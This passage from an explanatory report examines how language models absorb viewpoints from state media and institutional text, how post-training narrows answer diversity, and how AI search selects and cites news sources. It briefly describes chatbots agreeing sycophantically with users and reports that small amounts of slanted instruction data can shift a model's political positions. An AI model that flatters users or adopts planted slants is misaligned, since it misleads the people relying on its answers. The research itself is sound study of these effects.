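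The researchers then used AI judges to compare more models. The difference between languages was greater in the more capable models. The rate was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The newer models on the companion website also give more favourable answers in Chinese.

Study 5 used real questions about Xi or the Chinese Communist Party, 822 from ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese. In a sample of political requests from the ChatGPT conversations, half were for a piece of writing such as a school essay, so some of this slant probably ends up in text that other people read.

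These comparisons show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not that state media is the reason. People who write in Chinese may view the government more favourably for other reasons, and censors delete much of what its critics write. Developers may also have done less post-training in Chinese. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. That fits Chinese state media's position, though it might also fit Chinese public opinion.

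Government pressure on a developer can affect a model's answers more than the language of the question does. DeepSeek-R1, whose Chinese developer must follow government limits on what chatbots may say, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions.

The audits also show that one model can give different accounts of the same government, depending on the question. Something similar might happen within a single language. For example, a question about "the regulation of short-stay accommodation" might produce an answer that resembles a council report, while "why can't I find a flat?" might produce one closer to posts on a tenants' forum.

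### Thirty-seven countries

In study 6, the researchers looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They chose 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, because the government of such a country can influence most of what people write in that language. They asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country, in English and in the national language.

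The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government compared with their answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. The pattern remained when the comparison language was Spanish or Chinese instead of English, and it did not appear for questions about the United States or China. When the team repeated the comparison with newer models and 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89.

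The correlation is too strong to dismiss easily, but press freedom is also correlated with many other things, including wealth and the amount of text online. Ordinary people also write more cautiously where criticism is dangerous, so a model trained on their posts could favour the government even if its training data included no state newspapers.

Waight and colleagues accept that each of the six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence on training data best fits all six. They seem right about the direction of the effect. Nobody outside the companies can say how large it is in a commercial model, because measuring it would require a copy of the model trained without the state's text.

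### Partisan text and slanted examples

In 2023, before the work on China, Feng and colleagues studied what happens when models train further on partisan text. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the models reflected the political bias of their training text, and the bias carried over to other tasks, such as detecting hate speech and misinformation. Those models were far weaker than today's, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

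In 2024, Chen and colleagues studied instruction data, the example questions and answers that developers use in post-training. They found that a small amount of ideologically slanted data could shift a model's positions, even on topics the examples didn't cover. This makes it harder to predict a model's views from its pretraining text, because a developer could train a model mostly on government reports and then change its stance with a modest set of examples.

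Text given to a model along with a question can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues gave models state media articles before asking them about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards the publishing country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners.

### A cleaner test

In all these experiments, the models had already been trained on many other kinds of text. A cleaner test would be to train two models from scratch, one only on government reports and news agency stories, and the other only on forums and campaign sites. If both gave the same range of views about rentals, that would be strong evidence against the claim that models repeat their sources' perspective.

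Researchers could also train a model only on text published before a certain date, such as newspapers from before women could vote. They could then ask it about women's suffrage and compare its answers with what governments, editors and campaigners wrote at the time. The model couldn't have picked up later opinions, but it could have learned the campaigners' arguments from reports of their speeches. The test would show whether its answers included those arguments.

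Neither design is easy to carry out. Waight and colleagues call it prohibitively expensive to train many models from scratch on different mixes of text. Forums and government reports also differ in style and subject, so a difference in answers might not come from their viewpoints. A model also needs some post-training before it can answer questions properly, and if the examples come from a modern assistant, they could reintroduce modern opinions.

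### From state media to ordinary institutions

Most institutional text in English comes from organizations that no government department directs, such as news agencies, scientific journals and statistics offices. Waight and colleagues argue that their reasoning applies to any large institution that makes a lot of text easy to obtain, including companies, interest groups and religious denominations. There are good reasons to expect ordinary institutions to have a weaker effect.

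English-language news outlets don't coordinate their wording. Scripted articles repeat the same phrases in many newspapers, which makes the phrases easy for a model to learn. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other text online and is used mostly in one country. English-language journalism produces a lot of text, but its wording varies and English has plenty of other text online. A news agency story that fifty papers print is closer to a script, at least until developers remove the duplicates.

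Institutions also disagree with one another. In the imaginary city, the housing department might support a cap, the tourist board might oppose it, and a university economist might blame the zoning rules. Training data from only these three sources would still include all three viewpoints. Training on institutional sources removes a viewpoint only if no institution expresses it, though it can change how common each viewpoint is.

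Much criticism of institutions comes from other institutions. Newspapers investigate governments, auditors criticize departments, and journals publish papers that contradict earlier ones. A resident who thinks the council undercounts holiday flats may have got the idea from a newspaper. In China, by contrast, censorship removes criticism while coordinated messaging increases praise. Quality filters can also remove critics' pages, but mostly because of how the pages are written.

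Figures on small languages suggest that editorial control matters more than the volume of state-funded text. State media supplies 7.8% of web pages in Belarusian, mostly from controlled outlets, and 7.7% in Norwegian Nynorsk, one of two written forms of Norwegian, all from independent outlets. If volume were enough to make models favour a government, Norway should resemble countries with a controlled press. But study 6 found no such slant in the countries with the freest press, which include Norway. The comparison is loose, because Nynorsk is the less common form and Waight and colleagues may not have used it.

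A model can repeat an institution's perspective without favouring the government. Institutions that argue with each other can still agree on which numbers count as evidence and whose opinion is worth quoting. The housing department, the tourist board and the economist might all rely on the official count of holiday flats. A model trained on their reports would learn three positions on the cap and no reason to doubt the count. This can happen without any coordination, and a test that scores answers as favourable or unfavourable to the government wouldn't detect it.

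Waight and colleagues also studied one case outside the media, using 41 vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries. They conclude that public health bodies can influence models too, and that this influence depends partly on whether a language is spoken mainly in one country. But an official schedule correctly states when a country vaccinates its children, so a model that repeats it is accurate. The result doesn't show that the same model would adopt a health ministry's opinion on whether vaccination should be compulsory.

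An answer can also use a source's text without adopting its view by naming the source. "The council counts 2,000 holiday flats, but tenants' groups dispute the figure" attributes the number to the council. "There are 2,000 holiday flats" states the council's figure as fact, and the reader can't tell where it came from. Waight and colleagues describe this loss of origin as laundering, and it could happen with any institution's text.

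The evidence that models absorb a perspective from their sources is strong for coordinated text but much weaker for ordinary institutional text. Models seem more likely to pass on a blind spot that institutions share than the opinion of any single institution.

### Do chatbots favour existing policies?

In October 2026, several news reports described chatbots as defenders of the status quo, which could look like evidence that the models had absorbed an institutional outlook. The reports were based on *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo in Canada. The paper covers 11 models and 7,548 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and policy.

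In one scenario from the policy experiment in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. In one version the pause is a proposal, and in the other it is an existing rule that the staffer is considering repealing. One chatbot advised against both introducing the pause and repealing it.

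The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, which gave 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. On average, the chatbots supported a plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. Two newer models showed the same pattern. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation.

News coverage also reports that the odds of support were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two averages, 70% and 34%, imply odds only about 4.5 times higher (70/30 divided by 34/66). The larger figure may come from a statistical model that compares similar scenarios with each other.

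The effect was less clear outside policy. The researchers found no strong sign of it in advice on recipes or heating, and they call a similar result for electric cars tentative. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that the models recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, but in both countries less often than people were buying them.

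#### Other explanations

Some of this caution may be reasonable. Somebody probably thought an existing rule was worth having, and repealing it has drawbacks. An adviser who knew nothing else could sensibly treat the two versions of the turbine question differently.

The models may also have learned the habit from people in general. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023) surveyed a large, nationally representative sample about a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. People rated the layout lower when told it was planned than when told it was already in place. A model could learn this preference for existing arrangements from forum posts as easily as from government reports.

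Language models also favour the status quo when institutions aren't involved. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) used 24 simulated people to repeat a 1988 experiment in which they chose between four ways of dividing a safety budget. All the models tested tended to choose the option that the prompt described as current, though GPT-4o did so less.

A chatbot may also be agreeing with the user. Someone who asks about "our existing policy" may seem to support it, and the sycophancy that Mundada and colleagues observed could lead the chatbot to support it too.

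Finally, a model may favor inaction, whatever the result. Keeping an old rule and rejecting a new one both require no action. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *OMIT the Action*, using 218 pairs of moral dilemmas. In one pair, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend waits for your instruction, and in the second, the friend will go ahead unless you stop them. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second, so it is choosing inaction rather than an outcome.

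The eight models did this in between 6% and 55% of the pairs. In each of the three families where the researchers tested two sizes, the larger model did it less. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49% in the small version to 11% in the large one. The average rate was 30% on the dilemmas used here, which the researchers had selected for disagreement between moral theories, and 17% on a random selection.

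Models of different sizes in one family usually learn from much the same text, so a gap that large suggests that the sources don't fully explain it. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, and that most models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. They then made a more direct comparison, between models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that both biases probably come from the fine-tuning.

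## How post-training narrows the range of answers

Many researchers also blame post-training for the sameness of AI answers. Some narrowing is intentional, since a base model might continue a question about short-term rentals with an estate agent's advertisement or three more questions, neither of which helps the user. But training that discourages such replies can also make the model less likely to give arguments about zoning.

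### What each kind of training rewards

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers give the model prompts with example answers, usually one per prompt, and adjust it to make those answers more probable. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that a model would meet this goal perfectly by giving that one answer every time. Fine-tuning can also teach a model a range of answers. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model on the full spread of Americans' answers to survey questions, and the model's answers to new questions also moved closer to the public's.

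In *preference optimisation*, people or programs compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a program that scores answers by predicting the raters' choices. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method (DPO) that trains the assistant directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model. Both methods make losing answers rarer, including those that lost narrowly.

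Many developers add a stage of *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model attempts maths problems or programming tasks, a program checks the results, and training makes successful attempts more probable. If one way of solving a problem succeeds most often, training reinforces it most. This stage has little to do with politics, but it changes the same model that later answers political questions.

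### How a small difference in reward grows

Reward training usually balances two aims. The model should earn a high average reward, but it pays a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, typically the version that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known solution to this problem:

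π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer, *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The reference model gives that answer with probability π_ref(y|x), and π\*(y|x) is its probability after ideal training. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose a reference model supports a cap on rentals in 60% of its answers and defends the owners in 40%. Answers that support the cap receive 0.5 more reward, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the odds of a pro-cap answer by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The odds rise from 1.5 to about 223, so the model now supports the cap in about 99.6% of its answers. If both kinds of answer receive the same reward, the split stays at 60 to 40.

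Reward models are usually based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in reward between two answers is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the share of raters who prefer the first answer. A gap of 0.5 therefore corresponds to about 62% of raters, which is far from unanimity. The table shows how often the language model would support the cap after ideal training if it supported it 60% of the time before.

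| Raters who prefer the pro-cap answer | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 51% | 0.04 | 61% | 69% | 98.8% |
| 62% | 0.5 | 71% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

Even at the mildest setting, β = 1, with 62% of raters in favour, the model supports the cap 71% of the time. This is more often than either the raters or the reference model did, because the formula multiplies the two leanings. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show that this bias remains even if the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly. With no penalty, a 51 to 49 vote is enough for the ideal model to give the majority's answer every time. They call the extreme case, in which minority preferences practically vanish, *preference collapse*, and cite Santurkar and colleagues' finding that models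 often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99%.

A stronger penalty only partly solves the problem. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure towards a single answer, and that the penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it. A strong penalty also limits the improvements that developers want, and it doesn't help views that were already rare. If the reference model makes the zoning argument in 1% of its answers and all views earn equal rewards, the share stays at 1% whatever β is.

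The formula describes a perfectly trained model. Real training stops earlier, so the percentages in the table indicate a direction and aren't forecasts.

### One score for raters who disagree

The data used to train a reward model normally records which answer was preferred but not who chose it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the danger with an imaginary assistant for college applicants. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their ratings makes the assistant mention the grant less. This benefits most users slightly, but the students who need the grant may never hear of it.

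Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward learned from a mixed population averages the groups' preferences, weighted by size, and fits small, unusual groups worst. In an experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive text and hardly cared about length, while the minority wanted concise text and hardly cared about tone. The trained model wrote very positive text but did not keep it concise. The minority lost out even though a short, positive review would have satisfied both groups.

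But averaging doesn't always favour the largest group. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, the learned reward ranks answers by *Borda count*, the average share of raters who would choose an answer over each alternative.

For example, suppose support for the cap falls to 54%, while 36% side with the owners and 10% blame the zoning rules. Raters compare a pro-cap answer, a pro-owner answer and a survey of those two positions. Supporters of the cap and of the owners each rank their own answer first and the survey second. Those who blame zoning rank the survey first and the pro-cap answer last. The pro-cap answer is therefore preferred to each alternative by 54% of raters. The survey is preferred to the pro-cap answer by 46% and to the pro-owner answer by 64%, an average of 55%. This gives the survey the highest reward, even though most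 raters rank the pro-cap answer first.

This may be one reason why assistants so often give measured, two-sided replies, even though these leave out the zoning argument.

### Reviews that are nearly all positive

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers with human text for the same task that was probably in the models' training data. They call a loss of variety relative to that text *generative monoculture*. In one test, they took 742 books with ten Goodreads reviews each, had models write up to ten reviews of each book, and used a classifier to label every review positive (1) or negative (0). The table gives the share of books whose average label was above 0.95, which in effect means that every review was positive.

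| Who wrote the reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, Llama 2 after supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, after RLHF | 82.1% |

The base model's reviews were almost as mixed as people's, so pretraining had not removed the criticism. The figure reached 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the ordinary prompt. Someone who asked them about a book that divided readers would have learned little about why some disliked it.

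Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat come from different teams that used different data, so the gap between them doesn't prove that RLHF is worse than supervised fine-tuning. Simple remedies only partly solved the problem. Telling Llama 2 Chat to write as various named people lowered the share of books with only positive reviews from 82.1% to 58.1%. More random sampling helped somewhat, but at high settings much of the text became incoherent.

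Narrowing can be useful. In the programming half of the research, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet used a smaller range of algorithms than human programmers, but their solutions were correct more than twice as often and ran faster. All these models are now old, but the book-review half is still valuable because it compares post-trained models with their own base model and with human writing.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

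Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3 through each stage of post-training. The model comes in three lines that share a base model:

- The Think line learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two teacher models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- The Instruct line began with Think's fine-tuned version and continued with about 2.2 million examples from a broader set of sources, followed by the same two later stages.
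- The RL-Zero line skipped the first two stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from maths to story writing, and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
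|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct ended almost equally narrow but lost their variety at different stages. Think lost nearly all of it during fine-tuning, when it copied two teachers. The broader examples then restored some variety to the Instruct line, a median of 40% of what Think's fine-tuning had removed, before DPO removed much of it again. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affects where the loss occurs, so no single method is responsible for all of it. They recommend using more teachers. But the two lines also differ in their starting point and in whether the examples include reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

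The models' wording didn't become repetitive. In story writing, Think used a much more varied vocabulary than the base model, even though its stories were more alike in meaning. Turning off Think's step-by-step reasoning didn't restore the lost variety.

RL-Zero's answers stayed varied even though its training had no penalty for moving away from the base model. Without that penalty, a model that maximised its reward perfectly could have given only one answer per prompt. RL-Zero probably kept its variety because training ended long before that point and many of the rewards were for checkable tasks, so training did little to change its other answers. The variety came with lower accuracy, with RL-Zero models solving 50% to 61% of the problems in a school maths test, against 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

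#### Separating lost mistakes from lost variety

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all the answers and once among only the correct ones. For example, if diversity fell by 0.20 among all the answers (from 0.30 to 0.10) and by 0.10 among the correct ones (from 0.20 to 0.10), half of the overall fall would be real narrowing and the other half would come from the removal of mistakes.

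Real narrowing made up 83% of the fall on a test of following format instructions, 57% to 64% in maths, 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another. The results can therefore support either the view that the loss is harmful or the view that it is quality control, depending on the task.

This method doesn't work on contested questions because nobody has a list of correct answers. Think's diversity fell by 78% on questions from PRISM, the collection that OvertonBench also drew on. Some of the lost diversity may have been rambling or irrelevant text, since an AI judge preferred the trained models' answers to the base model's more than 80% of the time. By a separate measure, Think's answers still contradicted one another on balance, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues say that they can't tell whether the remaining contradictions are different opinions or plain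 inconsistency. They also can't identify which perspectives disappeared.

### Were the favourites there already?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that post-training mostly reveals a sameness that models learned in pretraining. They used metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope because metaphors make it easy to see which idea a model chose.

They first fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other topics, which taught it the format "time is a ..." without suggesting an image for any of the five topics. Most of the topics still had a clear favourite, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. On average, the most common image for each topic made up 39% of the answers.

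The researchers then added one example per topic. When the example used the image that was already most common, that image's average share rose to 69%. When it used the sixth most common image, that image's share reached between 1% and 12%. When it used an implausible food image, such as "time is a sandwich", the model never used it, and the original most common image kept an average share of 32%. Fine-tuning thus strengthened existing preferences far more easily than it created new ones.

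Fine-tuning could still create them. The model learned the sandwich once it appeared five to seven times, in less than 1% of the examples. A determined developer could easily include that many, so the researchers' description, "amplified, but not introduced", is too strong.

Fortier and colleagues also tested base models. Given only the words "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama's base model compared time to many things, from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of those words, 87% of its metaphors used a river. Olmo 3's base model chose a thief 85% of the time, and Qwen3's did so 76% of the time. None of these models had been post-trained as an assistant, but their pretraining data may have included chatbot-style text. The researchers suggest this exposure as one reason Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge.

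#### How both accounts can be right

Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety of a base model's answers with that of the assistant made from it. Fortier and colleagues investigated where the assistant's most common answers come from. A base model's answers vary because it can imitate many kinds of writer. Post-training makes it write as a helpful assistant nearly every time, and the answers typical of that character may come from pretraining. Post-training would then reduce variety even if it added no new answers.

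In the reward formula, π_ref represents the tendencies a model already has, and exp(r/β) strengthens or weakens them. The most common answer can also change between training stages. Olmo 3's base model tended to compare time to a thief when it wrote as an assistant, but the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues publish from its later stages all compare time to a river.

The researchers disagree more about what to do. Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied example answers would help much, while Karouzos and colleagues expect them to reduce the loss of variety. Fortier's team changed only a handful of examples in a small set and acknowledges that it didn't test large shifts in the data. The Instruct line regained variety after training on millions of broader examples. This is closer to how companies train models, but the comparison is less controlled.

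Under either account, counting words in the training text isn't enough to predict the most common answer. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency alone didn't predict which images models converged on, much as with Parikh's one-word answers. A view could therefore be fairly common in the training text and still rarely appear in answers.

### From metaphors to viewpoints

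Most of these tasks aren't political. Applying results from rivers and book reviews to the zoning argument is an inference, and it could be wrong if developers take special care with contested questions. Dierking and colleagues ran a more direct test. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism, and then trained models to favour one side.

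Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out. Even when told explicitly to answer from the other side, they increasingly gave the trained side's answer. RLHF and DPO had similar effects. The models failed to switch sides mainly because they could no longer identify which answer belonged to the other side; refusal explained only a small part of the failures. When the researchers retrained one model to identify the answers, it could again answer from either side as instructed on over 90% of the questions, and its default answers stayed largely the same.

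The models lost steerable pluralism more slowly when they answered in their own words, and some could still argue for a view after they had stopped choosing it from a list. The training was also deliberately one-sided, which companies' training usually isn't. The experiment shows that post-training can damage steerable pluralism, but not how often it does so in commercial models.

Ordinary trained models seem to change in a different way, by taking no side more often in their political answers. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark built from politicians' social media posts, neutral responses rose after fine-tuning from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. A neutral response may describe every side or none, so these figures could mean either more variety within an answer or less.

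The best evidence on real policy questions comes from *Narrowing the Horizon*, which compared base and post-trained models from eight families. Peter, Simperl and Devlin asked each model for the best or most promising solution to the climate crisis, using 64 wordings 50 times each, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics. Post-trained models mentioned renewable energy far more often than base models did. The odds that a large post-trained model mentioned it were about 45 times those for a smaller base model. Post-trained models mentioned social and political change, alternative economic systems and nuclear power less often.

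The same happened with poverty and homelessness. Large trained models mentioned worker retraining and universal basic income more often than the base models did, and pension and landlordship reform less often. Their odds of mentioning landlordship reform were about a twentieth of the base models' odds. Model size accounts for some of this, because the researchers compared small base models with large trained ones. Prompts that ask for the best solution in a single sentence also leave little room for a second idea, so longer answers might include some of the missing topics.

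Universal basic income is a radical idea, yet models mentioned it more often after post-training, so the pattern isn't simply that radical ideas disappear. The pattern also varies between trained models. Newer commercial models mentioned nuclear power much more often than the open models did, but they mentioned alternative economic systems even less.

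## How AI search chooses, ranks and cites its sources

Post-training shapes what a model answers from memory, but many assistants also read web pages before they reply. Retrieval can bring back arguments that earlier stages removed, and Wright and colleagues found that it raised the number of distinct claims in AI answers. But a zoning reformer's blog can affect an answer only if the system finds, reads and uses it, and each step can favour better-known sites.

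### From a question to a few citations

An AI search system first decides whether to search. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about health, politics and the environment. Of the 2,848 answers, 8.8% cited no sources. Such answers probably come from what the model learned in training, where widely discussed outlets have an advantage.

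In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked models from four companies about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off. Models that couldn't answer often recommended news outlets instead. They did so 6,845 times, and 63% of the recommendations went to CBC News, *The Globe and Mail* or CTV News. Claude made 71% of the recommendations, so the pattern partly reflects one model's behavior.

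If the system searches, the model writes the queries. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, call this the model's first editorial decision. They recorded what five models searched for when asked about American Senate races. Claude searched for polling in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in 6%, while GPT and Gemini mostly searched for positions and rarely for polling. The wording of a query could also matter. A model might turn "should we stop people letting flats to tourists?" into "short-term rental regulation housing supply effects", a phrase more typical of official studies than of campaign blogs.

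The system then looks up the queries in an index, a stored collection of web pages. Crawlers, the programs that gather these pages, visit large news sites often and small ones rarely, so a new post on a little-known site may not be in the index yet.

The search system then ranks the pages. BM25, an old but still common method, scores a page by how often it contains the query's words and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrievers compare embeddings instead, so they can match a page that makes the same point in different words. Web search engines also use measures of a site's standing, such as how many other sites link to it, which directly favours established outlets.

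A system's *default ranking* is the order in which it places sources when the user has not asked for a particular kind. It has more influence in AI search than in an ordinary list of links because the model reads only the pages near the top. Suppose the zoning reformer's blog ranks twelfth. Someone using a search engine could scroll down to it, but if an AI search system gives the model only the top ten pages, the blog has no effect on the answer.

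#### What the model cites

A model may not cite every source it retrieves. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that the average number of sources cited per answer ranged from 7.3 for Gemini to 14.7 for ChatGPT.

An outlet's name can influence which sources a language model picks. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, collected news articles from 2024 labelled as left-leaning or right-leaning in stance. Language models cited left-leaning sources notably more often than BM25 and dense retrievers did. In controlled experiments, the researchers traced this to a preference for outlets known as left-leaning rather than for left-leaning content. The models could identify an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name but were poor at inferring them from an article's text.

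This suggests that a model could be more likely to cite an argument in a famous newspaper than the same argument on an unknown site. Developers could try hiding sources' names while the model chooses, though a name is also a useful clue to whether a source is reliable.

Readers may not notice which outlets the model chose. When Bridgman and Owen turned web search on, 52% of the answers linked to at least one Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. This is easy to change, since the models named the outlet in 74% (Grok) to 97% (Claude) of their answers when the researchers named it in their question and asked for citations. Links alone do less to inform people. In a survey by the Reuters Institute, a research centre for journalism at Oxford, only a third of users said they consistently clicked on the sources in AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never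 did.

### Which publishers a system can reach

Publishers can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in robots.txt, a file on their websites. This works only if the crawler's operator honors the request.

The BBC's case illustrates how much access matters. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, audited four AI tools using 100 British news queries (IPPR, *Revealed*, 2026). According to Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026), the researchers ran the audit in October and November 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the queries, which covered subjects from politics to sport. The researchers collected more than 2,500 links from the text of the answers. The BBC, Britain's most widely used news source, never appeared in the answers from ChatGPT or Gemini, but it appeared in 36% of Perplexity's answers and 52.5% of Google's AI Overviews, the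 summaries that Google places above its search results.

The contrast between Google's two products, Gemini and AI Overviews, is the most informative part. A publisher could opt out of Gemini without losing its place in Google Search, but opting out of AI Overviews made it less visible there. The products may also differ in other ways, and Google wrote an AI Overview for only 61 of the 100 queries, but a gap between none of the answers and more than half of them is hard to explain without the opt-out.

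Perplexity cited the BBC more than any other news source even though the BBC blocks its crawler. Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, accused Perplexity of using disguised crawlers. Perplexity replied that it respects robots.txt and had changed its agreements with outside crawling companies so that those companies would too.

Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research in which reputable news sites were more likely to block AI crawlers than sites that spread misinformation. Campaigners, companies and governments that want to spread a message have little reason to block crawlers. Blocking could therefore make propaganda easier to retrieve than good reporting, but it could also help a small group such as the zoning reformers, whose pages any crawler can copy.

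#### Paywalls

A paywall does little to keep an article's reporting out of AI answers. Bridgman and Owen asked models about 140 articles that seven Canadian outlets published in February 2026. The answers covered some of an article's distinctive reporting in 64% of cases when it was behind a paywall and 70% when it was free. The models probably found most of the paywalled stories elsewhere, since news agencies sell their stories to many outlets and rival newsrooms report the same events. Some models also cited paywalled pages directly and reproduced long passages, which suggests that retrieval programs may be able to get past paywalls that stop human readers.

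The researchers point out that a paywall works only if no free site offers a substitute. News is easier to replace than argument. Ten sites may report that the council voted to cap rentals, but if only one columnist connects the vote to the zoning rules, her paywall could keep that argument out of an AI answer.

#### Licences

A licence gives an AI company permission to use a publisher's articles, usually for a fee. Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* (2023) reported an early deal between OpenAI and Axel Springer, the German company that owns *Bild* and *Die Welt*. ITPro's *Axel Springer's OpenAI deal raises IP questions for digital savvy media firms* reports that Axel Springer supplies the content for ChatGPT's summaries and extracts, and that ChatGPT links to the original articles, which stay behind the paywall. ChatGPT's answers can therefore include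 material from a licensed outlet that other systems may be unable to get.

Few publishers have such agreements. Madhav Chinnappa, who worked at Google for more than a decade, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seemed to be signing one licence per country, usually with the largest publisher, and that Google seemed to be signing only a handful more. Almost all of Denmark's news publishers negotiate together, and none has a licence with OpenAI. In February 2026 they announced that they were suing the company.

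### How concentrated the citations are

IPPR's audit found that each tool relied heavily on one news outlet.

| Tool | Most-cited news outlet | Answers that cite it | Its share of links to news outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | *The Guardian* | 58% | 27% |
| Gemini | *The Guardian* | 53% | 37% |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% |

The two percentages differ because most answers cite several outlets. On average, the top outlet received four times as many links as the next. *The Telegraph* appeared in 4% of ChatGPT's answers, *GB News* in 3%, *The Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none. The experiment was small, and IPPR notes that the sources an AI tool cites can change overnight.

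#### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Economists measure the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Here *s*₁ is the first outlet's share of the links, *s*₂ the second's, and so on. The index reaches its maximum of 10,000 when a single outlet gets every link.

Suppose a system answers many questions about the rentals debate and gives 50% of its links to a national newspaper, 30% to a broadcaster and 20% to a local paper. Squaring these percentages and adding the results gives an index of 3,800 (2,500 + 900 + 400). Dividing 10,000 by the index gives an effective number of about 2.6 equally cited outlets. The logarithmic formula gives 2.8 for the same shares, because squaring puts more weight on the largest outlet.

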